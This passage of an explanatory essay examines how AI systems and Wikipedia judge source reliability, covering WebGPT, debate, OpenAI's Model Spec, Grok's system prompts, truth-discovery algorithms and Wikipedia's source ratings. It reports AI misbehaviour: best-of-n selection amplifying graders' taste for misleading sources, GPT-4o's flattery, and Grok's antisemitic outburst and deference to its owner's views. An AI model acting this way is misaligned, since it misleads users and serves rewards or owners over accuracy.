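The team's other worry would remain even with better rules. Training on graders' approval rewards a model for choosing references that graders find convincing, whether or not those references reflect the evidence fairly. The model doesn't need any intention to deceive. Suppose that 5% of its draft answers to some question rest on a misleading page, and that graders find this page more convincing than any other. A reward model that has learned their taste will give these drafts the highest scores. If the model writes n drafts and keeps the best-scoring one, the probability that the user gets the misleading page is

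1 − 0.95^n

This is 5% for one draft, and 19%, 56% and 96% for 4, 16 and 64 drafts, the numbers that the three main versions of WebGPT used. The values are illustrative, and the same arithmetic helps the user if the most convincing page is also the best one. Choosing from more drafts amplifies whatever the graders reward, so their mistakes about sources do more harm.

Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of this cherry-picking in the model's habit of accepting a question's assumptions. They expected the problem to get worse with more capable models and more subjective questions. A model that could fill in web forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reference that looked reliable, but WebGPT could only run searches and follow existing links. The team also warned that citations make an answer look more authoritative, so users may rely on it too much.

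They proposed debate as a remedy, an idea that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues had put forward in 2018. Developers train models to find evidence both for and against a claim, rather than to defend one answer, and a person judges the result. On the wish question, one side might quote the page about the power of thought, and the other might point out that its author sells courses on the subject. The opposing side has an incentive to mention what an answer leaves out, which a grader would otherwise have to notice unaided.

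The judge still has to decide which side's evidence is better. Levy's objection to judging experts by their arguments applies here, since the more skilful debater may win without being right. Debate should help most when the judge can check the decisive point, for example by looking up a quotation that one side has taken out of context, and less when the sides disagree about which sources are reliable. Debaters from the same model may also share blind spots, and then neither would point out the error.

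### Standards and institutions for truthful AI

WebGPT's developer wrote the rules, hired the graders and trained the model. In *Truthful AI* (2021), Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider how society, rather than a developer, might set and enforce such standards. They distinguish an honest system, which asserts only what it believes, from a truthful one, which asserts only what is true. They prefer to aim for truthfulness, partly because it can be judged without settling what an AI system believes. A standard of honesty would also leave a loophole, because training that rewarded false statements could produce a system that sincerely believed them and so passed every test of honesty.

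No system can be right about everything, so *Truthful AI* proposes the weaker requirement of avoiding "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognize as unacceptably likely to be false. The standard would rise as systems improved. It also extends naturally to sources, since repeating a false claim from a bad page would be negligent if current systems could have recognized that the page was bad. The wish answer seems like a good candidate for a negligent falsehood, though someone would have to show that a system of 2021 could have recognized the problem.

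Evans and colleagues suggest two kinds of institution to apply the standard. Adjudication bodies would rule on particular statements that someone had challenged, while certification bodies would assess whether a whole system was robustly truthful. The industry or governments could set up these bodies.

They worry most that political interests could capture the bodies that judge truth and use them for censorship or propaganda. Even without capture, official judgments could become entrenched, making mistakes harder to correct. They therefore want the rules to target only egregious untruths and to leave room for reasonable disagreement. AI systems should be free to propose unconventional theories, and adjudicators should not be strongly bound by precedent. These safeguards would limit the damage from honest mistakes but would do less against a captured body, because it would also decide what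 counts as egregious.

Nakano and colleagues pointed out a more immediate difficulty. Principles like these were still far from the very specific criteria needed to train a model. In practice, whoever sets those criteria decides which sources the model favours.

### OpenAI's written rules

Developers now publish some of the rules they want their models to follow, as OpenAI does in its *Model Spec* (2025). Under the October 2025 version, a model that answers a factual question should use "evidence-based information from reliable sources" and emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support. On topics with several perspectives, it should describe the significant views, particularly those with support from reliable sources, and give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and evidence.

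These passages name a standard but don't define "reliable", so whoever trains the model still has to decide which references to trust, as WebGPT's graders did. Acceptance and evidence can also conflict, as they do when a popular remedy has failed its trials.

One of the document's examples shows how hard the standard is to apply. A user asks for the population of Paraguay. The approved answer comes from a web search and gives about 6.97 million, citing the website Worldometer's reworking of United Nations data. The disapproved answer gives 6.11 million, citing Paraguay's 2022 census, and OpenAI objects that this figure is probably out of date. But the approved figure, which is for January 2025, is 14% higher. Few countries grow that much in under three years, so the two sources probably have different figures for 2022 as well. Choosing the more recent figure doesn't settle whether the census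 or the estimate is more accurate.

The rules on uncertainty are more specific. They rank a confident right answer highest, then a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and, last, a confident wrong answer. Models should express uncertainty when it would or should change what the user does, and be more careful when an error could cause serious harm. This fits the idea that a claim needs stronger support when relying on it could lead to a greater loss. One suggested phrase is "If my sources are correct", which at least warns the user that the answer is no better than its sources.

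Outside developers who build products on OpenAI's models can override the default of objectivity. In another of the document's examples, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI notes that the user may not know about the instruction. A reader of the published rules therefore can't be sure which ones apply in a particular app.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company revised the document in December 2025 and again in August 2026. The August revision clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which WebGPT handled poorly in questions about conspiracy theories. In January 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, replaced its list of principles with a longer, explanatory "constitution" of about 23,000 words, according to the encyclopedia article *Model specification (artificial intelligence)*.

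OpenAI says that its models don't yet fully reflect its published rules. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of such gaps, cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, although OpenAI's rules discouraged this. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which gives a model an incentive to please the people rating it. WebGPT's developers had worried about the same incentive in their own method, which used graders instead of users.

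### Grok's instructions on the media

Elon Musk's company xAI has put rules about sources in the system prompt of its chatbot Grok. A system prompt contains instructions that the model receives along with the user's messages. The programmer Lucas Hansen told Fortune (2025) that changing it can alter a model's behaviour quickly, without a full update. A prompt can name sources to trust or distrust, and the Icelandic researchers later tested a list of trusted sites.

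An owner's interests can enter such rules. In an early example, VentureBeat reported on screenshots in which the prompt for Grok 3 included the instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Evans and colleagues feared that political interests would capture a public body, but this rule protected the company's own owner. It excluded sources for their conclusions, regardless of their track record.

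In May 2025 an employee added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa to Grok's prompt without authorization, and Grok repeated the idea in public. TechCentral reports that xAI, lacking public trust, promised to publish its system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. Around the same time, according to Fortune, the company instructed Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. In early July it went further and told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.

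The July instruction on the media is defensible if read narrowly, since it covers viewpoints rather than factual reports, and opinion columns do usually take a side. But it requires the model to presume bias in a whole class of sources before reading them, and it doesn't require the same suspicion of a blog or a social media post. Nguyen's echo chambers depend on the same kind of advance distrust. A model that applied the instruction loosely could discount accurate reporting and rely on worse sources.

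The Decoder reports that in early July, Grok made antisemitic comments, called itself "MechaHitler" and praised Hitler as a leader. The company apologized and temporarily withdrew the prompt. On July 11 it gave Grok new instructions, including one not to "blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media". On July 15 it returned to an earlier prompt that again allowed politically incorrect answers.

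The instruction on media bias may not have caused any of this. The Decoder connects the outburst with the instruction to be politically incorrect, and xAI had changed several lines at about the same time, so nobody can tell from the timing alone what effect each change had. Still, the speed of the changes shows how easily a company can rewrite its model's standard for sources.

Search also played a part in Grok's behaviour that month. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes a statement from xAI about the newer Grok 4. The model had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found a viral joke about "MechaHitler". This was a data void, a question on which few good pages exist, so poor ones dominate the search results. When users asked what it thought, Grok 4 searched for what xAI or Musk had said and followed that. By xAI's account, the model had reasoned that an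 AI has no opinions and should therefore align itself with the company. xAI responded by changing the prompts again.

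## Knowledge-Based Trust: computing reliability from agreement between sites

OpenAI and xAI both state their standards for sources in words. A search engine could instead calculate a site's reliability from the facts on its pages, without anyone listing good sites. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015), a research paper from Google, proposed a way to do this for much of the web.

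Search engines had mostly judged sites by the links to them. PageRank, the method behind Google's original ranking, gives a page a high score if many pages link to it, particularly if those pages have high scores themselves. The researchers objected that links mostly measure popularity. They defined a site's accuracy as the probability that a factual claim on it is correct, so covering little does not lower a site's accuracy.

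The software broke pages down into triples of a subject, a property and a value, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA). A computer can compare triples much more easily than prose. But nobody had the correct values for billions of triples, so the software had to estimate the facts and the accuracy of the sites at the same time.

### Estimating answers and accuracy together

Computer scientists call the general method truth discovery. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) explains that sources get more weight if they often give true information, and that information is more likely to count as true if it comes from sources with more weight. Because the weights and the judgments about what is true depend on each other, the program starts from a guess and updates each in turn.

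Suppose that a question has one right answer and n wrong ones, and that a source has accuracy A. In the basic model used by Dong and colleagues, the source gives the right answer with probability A and any particular wrong answer with probability (1 − A)/n. Dividing the first by the second gives nA/(1 − A), the factor by which the source raises the odds of its answer against any other. The program then works as follows:

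1. Give every source the same starting accuracy, such as 0.8.
2. Score each possible answer v by multiplying together the factors of the sources that give it. An answer that no source gives scores 1.
3. Turn the scores into probabilities: P(v) = score of v / total score of all n + 1 answers.
4. Re-estimate each source: new A = average of P(v) over the answers that the source gives.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the numbers settle.

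In the paper's example, four pages give Obama's nationality as USA and two as Kenya. With A = 0.6 for every page and n = 10, each page multiplies its answer's score by 10 × 0.6/0.4 = 15. USA scores 15⁴ = 50,625, Kenya scores 15² = 225, and the nine answers that no page gives score 1 each. The probability of USA is therefore 50,625/50,859, or 0.995.

Much of that certainty comes from assuming that a mistaken page is equally likely to give any of ten wrong answers. If USA and Kenya were the only possible answers, the factor would be 1.5 and the probability only 0.69. The lower probability may be more accurate for a rumour, because people who repeat a rumour all make the same mistake.

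On a yes-or-no question, n is 1 and the factor is A/(1 − A). Suppose that the odds are even to begin with, that a source of accuracy 0.9 answers yes, and that some sources of accuracy 0.7 answer no. The first source multiplies the odds of yes by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each independent opponent multiplies them by 0.3/0.7 = 3/7:

| Opposing sources | Odds of yes | Probability of yes |
|---|---|---|
| Two, independent | 9 × (3/7)² = 1.65 | 1.65/2.65 = 0.62 |
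| Three, independent | 9 × (3/7)³ = 0.71 | 0.71/1.71 = 0.41 |
| Three, all copied from one original of accuracy 0.7 | 9 × 3/7 = 3.86 | 3.86/4.86 = 0.79 |

The good source outweighs two mediocre ones but not three, unless the three are copies.

This example takes the accuracies as known. *Towards an axiomatic approach to truth discovery* (Singleton and Booth, 2022) gives an example that shows where they come from. Four people label two images. Two of them, here called Ann and Ben, disagree about the first image, which nobody else labels. On the second image, Ben agrees with the other two people, and Ann disagrees with all three.

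Suppose that each image has two possible labels and everyone starts with an accuracy of 0.8, which gives each vote a factor of 4. Ben's label for the second image then has odds of 4³ to 4, or a probability of 0.94, while the first image is a tie at 0.5. Averaged over both images, Ben's accuracy is 0.72 and Ann's is 0.28. In the next round, the probability of Ben's label for the first image rises to 0.87, because his vote counts for it and Ann's vote now counts against her own label. Further rounds push his accuracy towards 1 and hers towards 0, which is far too confident after two images. Dong and colleagues therefore tested a version that pools pages from the same site when they yield fewer than five triples each.

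### Separating false pages from misread ones

Google's software used 16 programs to extract triples, and they made many mistakes. For example, a rule might extract "A is a citizen of B" from "A, the president of B", which is wrong when B is a company. Some of the same researchers had found in earlier work that extraction mistakes were far more common than false statements on the pages. Blaming the sites for these mistakes would have given many accurate sites low scores.

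The 2015 model therefore also estimates whether a page contains each triple. Let R be the probability that an extractor reports a triple that is on the page, and Q the probability that it reports one that isn't. A report multiplies the odds that the triple is there by R/Q, and the lack of a report multiplies them by (1 − R)/(1 − Q).

In the Obama example, five extractors read eight pages and produce 12 reports of USA and 12 of Kenya, so counting reports would give a tie. But on one page, the only extractor to report USA is a poor one, with R = 0.33 and Q = 0.22, so its report raises the odds that the page states USA by a factor of only 1.5. A good extractor, with R = 0.99 and Q = 0.01, doesn't report USA, which divides those odds by about 99, so the model treats the report as a misreading. The same calculation for every page gives the four pages for USA and two for Kenya used earlier, plus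 two that don't mention his nationality.

A site's accuracy is then the average probability that its triples are true, with each triple weighted by the probability that the site really contains it. A triple that was probably misread from the page therefore has little effect on the site's score. This weighting is an early answer to the problem of telling source errors from grounding errors.

The separation worked fairly well. The researchers collected impossible triples, such as those giving an athlete's weight as more than 1,000 pounds. The model put the probability of a correct extraction below 0.1 for 80% of these. But it did the same for 26% of the triples that matched Freebase, a public database of facts. Some of those may have been misreadings that happened to be true, but others were probably facts the sites deserved credit for.

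### Scores for 119 million pages

The researchers applied the model to 2.8 billion triples from more than 2 billion web pages. They scored only pages and websites with at least five triples that the model classified as correctly extracted, which came to about 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites. Nearly four in five of the 26 million websites had no score. Even on the websites that were scored, triples capture details such as nationalities and dates of birth but little of an argument or an explanation.

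About 52% of the scored websites were above 0.8, and the most common score was around 0.8. This may be because 0.8 was also the default starting value. If only one source answers a question and its accuracy is A, its answer scores nA/(1 − A) and each of the n other possible answers scores 1, so P(v), the probability that its answer is true, is exactly A. A site whose facts appear nowhere else therefore keeps its starting accuracy, whether those facts are true or invented.

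Dong and colleagues plotted trust scores against PageRank for 2,000 random websites and found almost no relation. They then checked 100 random websites with trust scores above 0.9 by hand, looking at ten triples from each. They judged 85 trustworthy, but only 20 of those had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the other 15 had too many trivial facts, such as a Hindi film site that mainly yielded the fact that its films were in Hindi.

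Fifteen gossip websites showed the opposite pattern. Fourteen ranked in the top 15% of websites by PageRank, but all 15 ranked in the bottom half for trust. Forums often had low trust scores too. On Yahoo Answers, for example, a user wrote that Catherine Zeta-Jones, who is Welsh, came from New Zealand.

The researchers drew the 100 sites from those that already had high trust scores, though a Washington Post report, quoted in WGBH's *What if web search results were based on accuracy* (2015), described them as a random sampling of pages. The check shows that PageRank undervalues many accurate sites, but it doesn't measure how many accurate sites got low trust scores or test whether searchers would have got better results.

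A Google spokesperson told Communications of the ACM's *True or False?* that Knowledge-Based Trust was research and that the company had no specific plans to use it in products. Google's John Mueller also said in March 2015 that it played no part in rankings, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2015). These statements don't cover later years, but they provide no evidence that the method ever reached Google's search results.

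### Finding the copies

The three copies in the yes-or-no example should count as one source, as in Goldman's guru argument, and a program that missed the copying would answer no instead of yes. The Google model treats sources as independent, and its developers acknowledged that detecting copies among billions of pages was still an unsolved problem. Bryan Murley, a professor of new media, described the same difficulty to *Communications of the ACM*. He could find 100 to 200 sites with the same information about the firing of a host of the television programme *Top Gear*, and wondered which one a program would rate most credible.

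Most methods for finding copies look for shared mistakes. If two independent sites each have accuracy 0.7 and a question has ten wrong answers, they make the same mistake with probability 0.3 × 0.3/10, or 0.9%. If one copies the other, the probability is 30%, 33 times as high. A shared right answer is much weaker evidence of copying, because its probability is 49% for independent sites and 70% for copies. Li and colleagues point out that these methods therefore work badly when a site copies from a good source, because there are few mistakes to find.

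Detecting copying also requires knowing which answers are mistakes, which is what the program is meant to work out. Some methods therefore estimate copying in the same loop as the answers and the accuracies, which can improve the results considerably. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (Waguih and Berti-Équille, 2014) describes four sources that list the employers of four computer scientists. Only one source is right about all four. TruthFinder, an early algorithm, gave all the sources the same score and got one employer right. DEPEN, which allows for dependence between sources, got three right.

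### Why agreement alone cannot identify truth

Even if every source were independent, the data could not determine which answers are true. Suppose a program has estimated the answers to a set of yes-or-no questions and an accuracy p for each site. Reversing every answer and replacing every p by 1 − p gives a second solution that fits the data equally well. If a site's answer is right in the first solution, it has probability p. In the second solution the same answer is wrong, and its probability is 1 − (1 − p), which is also p. An answer that is wrong in the first solution likewise has probability 1 − p in both.

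Three sites that are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time would produce the same pages as three sites that are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time in a world where every answer is the opposite. The claims taken together are equally probable under both solutions, so if the prior odds are even, no amount of further data from the same sites can show which is correct.

The method therefore has to assume that sources are right more often than not. A starting accuracy of 0.8 builds in this assumption, which is one way to break the circle in the problem of the criterion. The assumption seems safe for film stars' birthplaces, but not for topics, such as how to make wishes come true, that mostly attract people who believe a myth. It can also fail for technical reasons. Li and colleagues cite a task in which 62% of the true answers each came from only one or two of 18 systems.

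With more than two possible answers, the symmetry is no longer exact. Sources that err independently will usually give different wrong answers, so agreement is evidence of truth. But this doesn't help when many sources share the same falsehood.

A table in the survey by Li and colleagues shows how easy it is to rely too much on agreement between sources. Three sources give the birthplaces of six politicians. Sources 2 and 3 agree on Lincoln, Kennedy and Roosevelt. Source 1 agrees with Source 2 that Washington was born in Virginia, and with Source 3 that Obama was born in Kenya. All three give different birthplaces for Gandhi. In the survey, truth discovery selects Source 2's answer for every politician, so it correctly places Obama's birth in Hawaii even though the other two sources say Kenya.

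However, Sources 2 and 3 agree with each other three times, and each agrees with Source 1 once. A program that uses only agreement between sources therefore has no basis for choosing Source 2 over Source 3, which would put Washington's birth in Maryland. It could reach the survey's result only through a lucky tie-break over Gandhi or with outside information.

Dong and colleagues also tried using outside information, setting each source's starting accuracy by how well it matched Freebase. In the version without pooling, this cut the average squared error of the estimated probabilities from 0.105 to 0.054. The test relied largely on Freebase to decide which triples were true, so the result probably overstates the improvement somewhat. Still, the version of Knowledge-Based Trust that did best assumed that Freebase was right, rather than relying on agreement alone.

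### No algorithm wins throughout

Researchers have built many truth discovery algorithms. Waguih and Berti-Équille tested 12 of them on artificial data and five real data sets, and none was consistently the most precise. They also warned potential users that the algorithms depend on assumptions and settings that are hard to get right for the variety of information on the web.

The tests of these methods may be unreliable. Fang, Sheng and colleagues (2017) point out in *From Appearance to Essence* that researchers usually know the true answers for less than a tenth of a real data set. The share is 7.91% in a popular collection of book authors and 0.069% in one of biographies. They ranked 12 methods on artificial data for which they had all the answers, then repeated the ranking using only some of the answers. The order was not fully correct until they used about 60% of the answers, and below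 10% it kept changing.

Fang and colleagues proposed comparing methods without known answers, by calculating how probable each method's results make the observed claims. They report that this ranked the methods more accurately than a small set of known answers did. But on yes-or-no questions, a set of answers and its exact reverse can fit the claims equally well, so their approach also needs the assumption that sources are usually right.

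Singleton and Booth took a different route and asked which properties a good method should have, as economists do with voting systems. Four of these properties cannot all hold together:

- **Coherence:** a source whose claims are more believable ranks higher, and so does a claim whose sources are more trustworthy.
- **Symmetry:** the names of sources and claims make no difference.
- **Monotonicity:** if a claim ranks at least as high as another, one additional supporter puts it strictly ahead.
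- **Per-object independence:** the ranking of the answers to a question depends only on the claims about that question.

Ann and Ben show why. If the program has to judge each image separately, the first image is a tie, because each label has one supporter and names don't matter. On the second image, Ben's label wins by three to one. His two labels are then at least as believable as Ann's, and one is more believable. Coherence therefore requires the program to rank Ben above Ann, and his label for the first image above hers, which contradicts the tie.

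Singleton and Booth conclude that per-object independence should be dropped, which seems right, since the purpose of weighing sources is to use what other questions show about them. Without it, however, a site can be trusted on hard subjects because it was right about easy ones. Google's model can reduce this problem by scoring a site separately for each property, but only where the site has enough triples.

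Singleton and Booth also checked particular algorithms. Simple voting counts the sources that support each claim. Sums works in rounds. In each round, it scores each source by adding up the scores of its claims, scores each claim by adding up the scores of its sources, and then divides by the highest score. UnboundedSums works the same way but leaves out the division.

| Property | Voting | Sums | UnboundedSums |
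|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | No | Yes | Yes |
| Symmetry | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monotonicity | Yes | No | Conjectured |
| Claims with no link to a source or question don't affect it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Per-object independence (undesirable) | Yes | No | No |

Singleton and Booth assumed that sources don't collude, but on the open web a spammer could make Sums fail on purpose by building a block of sources that all make the same long list of claims. If every other source makes at most half as many claims, and every other claim has at most half as many supporters, the scores outside the block at least halve in each round and end at zero. Leaving out the division solves this particular problem, because the ranking settles even though the scores keep growing.

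### Weighted votes for a language model

Language models can now do the extraction, since they can answer a question from a page without first turning it into triples. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024) used this ability to apply truth discovery to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) in a system called RA-RAG. Their paper, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, later appeared at EMNLP 2025.

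RA-RAG retrieves documents from each source separately and has the model answer the question once per source. A checking program replaces any answer that the documents don't support with "I don't know", and another groups answers that mean the same thing. The sources then vote. To set the weights, the system first runs a set of fact-checking questions. Every source starts with a weight of 1. The system works out the winning answers, and calculates the share w of each source's answers that match them, leaving out the questions it could not answer. The new weight is

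v = Nw − 1

where N is the number of sources, which is also the largest number of different answers they could give. A source that does no better than a random choice among N answers gets a weight of zero. The system repeats the vote with the new weights until they settle.

One test question was when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* would come back. Of six sources, three had no answer, two gave November 2018 and one gave the correct answer, November 2017. A vote that counts the sources equally picks 2018. But RA-RAG had estimated the reliability of the two sources that gave 2018 at 0.26 and 0.32, and of the one that gave 2017 at 0.89. The formula converts these estimates to weights of 0.56, 0.92 and 4.34, so the weighted vote picks 2017.

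Hwang and colleagues created these sources artificially, generating true and false documents for questions from three standard collections, so that they could set how often each source was right. RA-RAG beat ordinary RAG and equal voting, and came close to a version that was given the true reliabilities. In a harsher test with nine sources, some were right only 10% of the time and the rest 90%. Equal voting did much worse once more than four sources were bad, while RA-RAG held up far better.

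The symmetry argument still holds despite this result. The questions had many possible answers, so bad sources could contradict one another. If most sources gave the same false answers, those sources would win the first vote, receive high weights and win the later votes too.

To save time, RA-RAG can consult only the four most reliable sources with relevant information. With 1,000 sources, this cut the text the model had to process by 99.1%, while accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%. Choosing the four most reliable sources without checking for relevance reduced accuracy to 68.9%.

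The researchers also estimated the reliability of three real sources. They turned the claims of two politicians and the posts of a breaking-news account on X into yes-or-no questions and had GPT-4o-mini check them against articles from Google News.

| Source | Claims | Actual share true | Estimated share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 0.165 | 0.175 |
| Politician B | 104 | 0.606 | 0.539 |
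| Account on X | 244 | 0.738 | 0.660 |

The estimates are close, but the test was favourable because the politicians' claims came from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and a news search may well have found its verdicts or reports about them. For the posts on X, which were newer and less widely covered, the system judged 79.5% of claims correctly, compared with 94.9% and 93.2% for the politicians. Hwang and colleagues expect difficulty with specialized topics, which few other sources cover. They also warn that if a reliable account were hacked, it could spread falsehoods before the system updated the account's weight.

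RA-RAG assumes that the sources it compares will agree on the truth more often than on any one falsehood, but it doesn't assume that any particular source is reliable. The test on real claims also relied on Google News to supply suitable sources.

### Fixed scores for kinds of source

A simpler approach is to decide in advance how far to trust each kind of source. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested this in July 2026 in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They multiplied each document's similarity to the question by a reliability prior, a number set before looking at the document's content. The priors were 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government, 0.75 for established news, 0.70 for reports by organizations, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user-generated content, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text. They chose these numbers by judgment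 rather than deriving them from data.

The test collection had 120 documents on health, ten of which the researchers had written to mislead. For each of ten questions, the system took the 15 most similar documents and reordered them with the priors. The share of relevant documents among the top five rose from 0.48 to 0.72, but a document counted as relevant if it was on the right topic, whether or not it was true. The share of misleading documents in the top five, a more telling measure, fell only from 0.32 to 0.28, or from 1.6 documents per question to 1.4, and it rose for two questions. With so few questions, a difference this small could easily be due to chance, and the researchers did no significance test.

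The gap between the highest and lowest priors also mattered. On four of the questions, the share of relevant documents was 0.50 without priors. It rose to 0.55 with a gap of 0.25, and to 0.80 with the original gap of 0.65. Widening the gap to 0.89 made no further difference.

The misleading documents were correctly labelled as AI-generated or user-generated, which made the test easier than the open web would be. A misleading page with a similarity of 0.80 scores 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24 if it is labelled AI-generated. If its author falsely labels it peer-reviewed, it scores 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76 and ranks above a genuine study with a similarity of 0.75, which scores 0.71. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon also tested false labels and found such documents harder to keep out. Their method assumes that some kinds of source are better than others, which is reasonable in medicine, and that the system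 can identify each source's kind correctly.

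## Wikipedia: editors rate sources by public discussion

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon set their reliability scores by their own judgment. On Wikipedia, volunteers debate the reliability of outlets one at a time and in public. Their decisions also matter outside Wikipedia because ChatGPT often cites it. Ong (2025) ranks Wikipedia second, after Reddit, in *The 50 Most-Cited Websites in ChatGPT (November 2026)*, a list that the marketing company Ahrefs updates.

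### Verifiable, not true

Wikipedia's verifiability policy, as worded in 2024, requires every claim to come from a published source with a reputation for checking facts. Even an editor who is certain of something may not add it until such a source has published it. Quotations, and any claims that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge, need a citation that directly supports them. Whoever adds the claim must supply the citation, and other editors may delete the claim if it has none.

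Editors don't rule on truth directly. If reliable sources disagree, the article should describe each view in rough proportion to its prominence. The policy once summed this up as "verifiability, not truth". Wikipedia's page on verifiability and truth explains that the phrase meant publication was required but didn't guarantee a place in an article. According to the same page, false information has got into Wikipedia because a reliable source had published it.

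The rule suits a project whose editors are mostly anonymous, because anybody with the cited textbook can check what it says, even though nobody can check whether the editor who cited it really is a retired cardiologist. The policy guards against grounding errors by demanding direct support, and against source errors mainly by relying on the outlet's reputation. An editor who knows that a newspaper has a date wrong can persuade the others to leave it out, but can't add the right date until somebody publishes it.

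### Reliable for what?

Editors judge a source by the claim it has to support. According to Wikipedia's perennial sources list, which summarizes their past discussions, they consider Amazon reliable for a book's release date but don't accept its customer reviews. They can use Arab News, which has close ties to the Saudi government, on topics unrelated to that government. The rating can also depend on when an article was published. Editors consider the technology site CNET generally reliable before October 2020 but generally unreliable from November 2022, when it began publishing error-filled articles written by AI.

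Wikipedia's editors rate the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organization that campaigns against antisemitism, differently depending on the subject. In June 2024, after a two-month debate among 120 editors, they rated it generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. They still consider it generally reliable on hate groups and extremism in the United States. More than 40 Jewish organizations criticized the decision, and the ADL condemned it as part of a campaign to delegitimize the organization.

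Bias alone doesn't disqualify a source, since an outlet can take a side and still get its facts right. But surprising claims need several high-quality sources. The policy cites Hume, who made the same point about improbable events.

### How an outlet gets its rating

Editors started the list in 2018. An outlet usually reaches it as follows:

1. Someone questions the outlet on the Reliable Sources Noticeboard, a public forum, or opens a formal request for comment.
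2. Editors discuss how well it meets Wikipedia's guideline on sources.
3. In a formal request, an editor closes the discussion with a statement of what the participants agreed on, if anything.
4. Editors add the outlet to the list, normally after two significant discussions or one formal request.
5. Anyone may reopen the question if there is new evidence or a new argument, or if the outlet has changed. Only a newer formal request can overturn an earlier one that is still up to date.

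After four calendar years without a discussion, the list marks most entries as stale, but the old rating normally stands. The outlet then has one of five ratings:

| Category | Practical effect | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | Editors may normally cite it within its expertise, but still decide how much weight it deserves | The Guardian, The Wall Street Journal |
| No consensus | Editors decide case by case | National Review, Salon |
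| Generally unreliable | Editors should normally avoid it, and never use it for information about a living person | The Daily Wire, Daily Kos |
| Deprecated | Editors may use it only in rare cases, such as uncontroversial facts about itself; the software may show a warning, which they can dismiss | Daily Mail, RT |
| Blacklisted | The software blocks links to it, unless a particular link has an exemption | Natural News, The Points Guy |

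Blacklisting is mainly a defence against spam. It is separate from deprecation, according to Wikipedia's page on deprecated sources, though some outlets are subject to both.

Editors can change a source's rating, as they have with Fox News. In 2010 they judged it politically biased but generally reliable. In July 2020 they withdrew that rating for politics and science, partly because the network had played down the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2022 they rated it marginally reliable on those subjects, and by June 2024 generally unreliable.

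Editors also correct procedural mistakes. In 2019 they deprecated the television channel 112 Ukraine as part of a batch of sources, without discussing it by name. Someone noticed this in 2020, and after another discussion editors removed it from the blacklist and agreed only that it was generally unreliable.

### The Daily Mail decision

In February 2017, after a formal discussion, editors of the English-language Wikipedia barred the Daily Mail, a British tabloid, as a source in most cases. It was the first outlet they deprecated. Supporters of the ban said the paper had a reputation for poor fact-checking, sensationalism and fabrication. Opponents replied that it was reliable on some subjects and might have been more reliable in the past.

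The Mail strongly contested the decision. Wales defended it, saying the paper ran stories that weren't true. The Times suspected in an editorial that the editors cared less about accuracy than about the Mail's opinions. Will Oremus, writing in Slate, thought the Mail richly deserved the rebuke.

The argument was mostly about track record, but a list of bad stories doesn't show how often a paper is wrong. Suppose critics prove that 100 of the 100,000 articles one paper prints in a year are false, and 25 of the 5,000 at another. The larger paper has four times as many known failures, but its error rate is 0.1%, compared with 0.5% for the smaller one. Fabrication is worse than ordinary error, though, because a paper that invents some stories gives readers a reason to doubt those they can't check.

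The ban can be sensible even if most of the Mail's articles are accurate. If a better newspaper has the same story, citing the Mail gains almost nothing, so by the earlier formula for stakes, a claim would have to be almost certain to justify the risk. This is why the prohibition applies especially when more reliable sources exist. The case for it is weaker for an old interview that appeared only in the Mail, which supports the opponents' point about subjects and periods. Editors reaffirmed the decision in 2018 and deprecated The Mail on Sunday in 2020.

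### How far the ratings affect citations

*Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* (2023) used the list's categories to label references and compared how long citations survived before and after a source's rating changed. The median lifespan of a citation fell by more than two-thirds once editors had deprecated or blacklisted its source. The criticism that led to the rating may have caused some of that drop, but the size of the drop suggests that editors act on the list.

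However, the list covers only sources that people have argued about. It had 356 domains in September 2021 and 880 by late 2025. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025), a guide to studying neutrality, cites a finding that only 23% of English-language articles cite any source on the list. In the other articles, editors have to apply the general policy themselves.

### Is the list politically slanted?

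In October 2025 Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the US Senate's commerce committee, complained about the list to the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia. In his letter, reproduced in the committee's *Chairman Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Left-Wing Ideological Bias on Wikipedia*, he contrasted the top ratings of CNN and MSNBC with the lower rating of Fox News on politics and science. He also contrasted the top rating of the Southern Poverty Law Center, which he called left-wing, with the deprecation and blacklisting of the conservative Heritage Foundation. He cited Manhattan Institute research that found more negative sentiment attached to right-leaning terms in Wikipedia's articles, though this is evidence about the articles' wording rather than the accuracy of the ratings.

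*Wikipedia Prohibits Content From 97% of Conservative News Websites* (Hoft, 2026) reports that editors allow 37 of 75 left-leaning outlets but only 2 of 75 right-leaning ones. The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing site that editors have deprecated, published the article in October 2026. The site chose the outlets itself, and the 97% in the headline includes outlets that are only partly restricted.

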